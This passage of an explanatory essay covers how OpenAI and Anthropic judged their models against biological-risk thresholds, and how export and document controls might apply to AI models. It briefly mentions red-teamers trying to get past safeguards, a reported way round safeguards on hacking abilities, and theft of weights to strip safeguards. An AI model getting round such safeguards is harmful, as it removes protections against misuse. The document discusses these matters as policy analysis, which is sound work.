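OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run programs for its user, a "High" label as a precaution. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company explains that it had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold for that label. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it released GPT-5. News coverage could make the precaution sound like a finding. Fortune (2025), for example, told readers that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. People make the same mistake when they cite the label as proof that chatbots help novices.

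*Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. That is reasonable when wrongly releasing a model could do far more damage than adding unnecessary safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, from the AI Agent Index, records that OpenAI also had outside help from SecureBio, which ran biological tests and tried to get past the safeguards. OpenAI warned that its tests showed only the minimum the model was capable of, because users might find better ways of prompting it.

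Tests on people were still rare in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic, evidently not counting OpenAI's 2024 experiment with GPT-4. Anthropic's trial was another test of what people could write. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results.

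A year later Anthropic had much more evidence, but still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 crossed the CB-1 threshold. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology planning tasks, for which Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability. Given these results and the expert reviews, Anthropic would have needed compelling evidence to decide that the model did not cross the threshold, whereas earlier the burden had been to show that a model was dangerous.

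CB-2 concerns trained and well-funded teams, and Anthropic's evidence on it was mixed. The crop exercise was the strongest sign that the model might replace specialists. Several outside experts also said that it had supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant. But the model seldom produced new ideas that reviewers thought worthwhile, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. In a separate trial, five three-person teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of a hypothetical attack plan, but every plan still had critical gaps. As in the second row of the first table, help with most steps was not enough.

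Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. The threshold is strict, because a model can help trained people a good deal without replacing a world-class specialist. The company still added safeguards. It released the model to the public as Fable 5, with filters that pass restricted biology questions to an older model, and offered Mythos 5 only to vetted users.

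In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1, a modest improvement, also fell short of CB-2, partly because it made mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. Such evidence can be subjective. Two of the chemists who reviewed the model rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero. Biologists who had tested both versions thought Mythos 5.1 was equal to Mythos 5 or worse.

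None of these decisions was based on a laboratory trial of the models in question. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check whether the biological designs would work and that AI models tend to do worse in real settings than on well-defined tests. The thresholds are therefore judgements about several of the steps, and neither company claims to have calculated the chance of finishing a project or the number of people who would try.

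### Controls on documents, people and materials

Because the chances of success at each step are multiplied together, halving the chance at any step, even an easy one, halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. A government can therefore put a control wherever it will inconvenience legitimate users least. The control needs to withstand repeated attempts, and it works best when each attempt is risky for the attacker. If every try at an illegal purchase has a 10% chance of alerting the police, ten tries have a 65% chance of alerting them at least once.

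Export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive goods or know-how abroad, already distinguish between technical data and technical assistance. *Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025), an opinion article about missile technology, describes technical data as blueprints, formulae, specifications, manuals and other written or recorded instructions, and technical assistance as instruction, training, skills, working knowledge and consulting. The distinction roughly follows the one between explicit and tacit knowledge, but instructions can count as data or assistance, depending on whether someone records them or gives them in person.

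Montiel argues that such transfers are especially dangerous because they are hard to trace and need to happen only once. This is less true of assistance than of a drawing. British laser builders went back to their sources or telephoned them, and Russian training did not teach Chinese workers all they needed to make a good jet engine. A programme that depends on an expert may need repeated meetings, which give the authorities more chances to notice. Montiel proposes requiring specialists to get a licence before sharing controlled knowledge in certain countries, and having laboratories use software to stop sensitive files from leaving their networks.

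| What the control covers | Who can refuse | Position after one successful transfer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Author, publisher or government | Anyone with a copy can make more | Others may work out the same facts |
| Personal assistance | The expert, an employer or a licensing office | The recipient keeps the lesson but may need the expert again | Conversations are hard to detect |
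| Materials and equipment | The supplier or customs | The recipient may need more | Many items have ordinary uses |
| Use of a model through a company's service | The company | The company can end the help at any time | It may not know who is asking or why |
| Model weights | Whoever holds them, before release | The recipient has a permanent adviser | Nobody can recall a copy |

Controls on materials don't depend on how much the buyer knows, so they still work if AI makes technical advice plentiful. They also delay programmes they can't stop, and Dennis argued that the delay gives governments time to act. But the controls fail when a group can make or steal what a supplier refuses to sell.

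The strictest control on documents is an American rule about nuclear weapons. Under laws passed in 1946 and 1954, information about their design and manufacture is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from public sources, unless the government has released it. The recruits in the Nth Country Experiment needed security clearances because the law would make their ideas secret. In 1976 a Princeton student, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from published information, and it became illegal to distribute his work in the United States.

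The born-secret rule covers new combinations of public facts, which can be more useful than the separate facts. Language models also offer their users such combinations. But the rule is difficult to enforce in a country that protects free speech. In 1979 the US government went to court over an article about the hydrogen bomb that the magazine *The Progressive* had put together from unclassified sources. It later dropped the case, and American courts have never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

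Officials also tried to limit publication about cryptography, the science of codes. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, considered asking for a new law in the late 1970s but settled for voluntary review of papers before publication. The arrangement lasted about a decade, then collapsed as companies and civilians found more uses for codes. Biology and AI have even more civilian users, so a born-secret rule for either would probably face the same difficulty.

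### Is a language model data or assistance?

In June 2026 the American government briefly required an export licence for two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable and Mythos. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner could use the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government was reportedly worried about a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, not about biology. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

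The Commerce Department often sends private letters like this about sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

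The letter fitted neither established category well. American law defines controlled technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify one. That item is obvious for a blueprint of a missile part, but a language model can answer questions about thousands of items, most of them harmless, and may not be strictly necessary for any. The regulations list "models" as a form of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, well before models of this kind existed.

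The letter also counted remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of online software was not an export, as long as the customer did not receive the underlying technology. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department did not yet have that power.

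In practice, a model that a company runs for its users is closer to technical assistance than to technical data. Its answers are written, but they are tailored to a particular person and problem, as a consultant's would be, and the company can stop providing them at any time. Unlike a consultant, the model can't demonstrate a movement or watch a beginner all day, and it serves millions of people the company has never met. Controls on assistance depend heavily on knowing who is being helped and why. Anthropic similarly argues that, for its own service, controlling access to dangerous biological content will require checks on users' accounts and institutions.

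Downloaded weights are closer to technical data, because anyone can copy the file and it only has to be transferred once. But the file also gives its owner continuing assistance, which no manual does. The US government planned to control some weights under a January 2025 rule, but the next administration chose not to enforce it. Such a rule can't affect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

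A company can also lose control of weights it never meant to release. Anthropic believes that if a sophisticated, well-funded state made a determined attempt to obtain Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, it would have a significant chance of succeeding.
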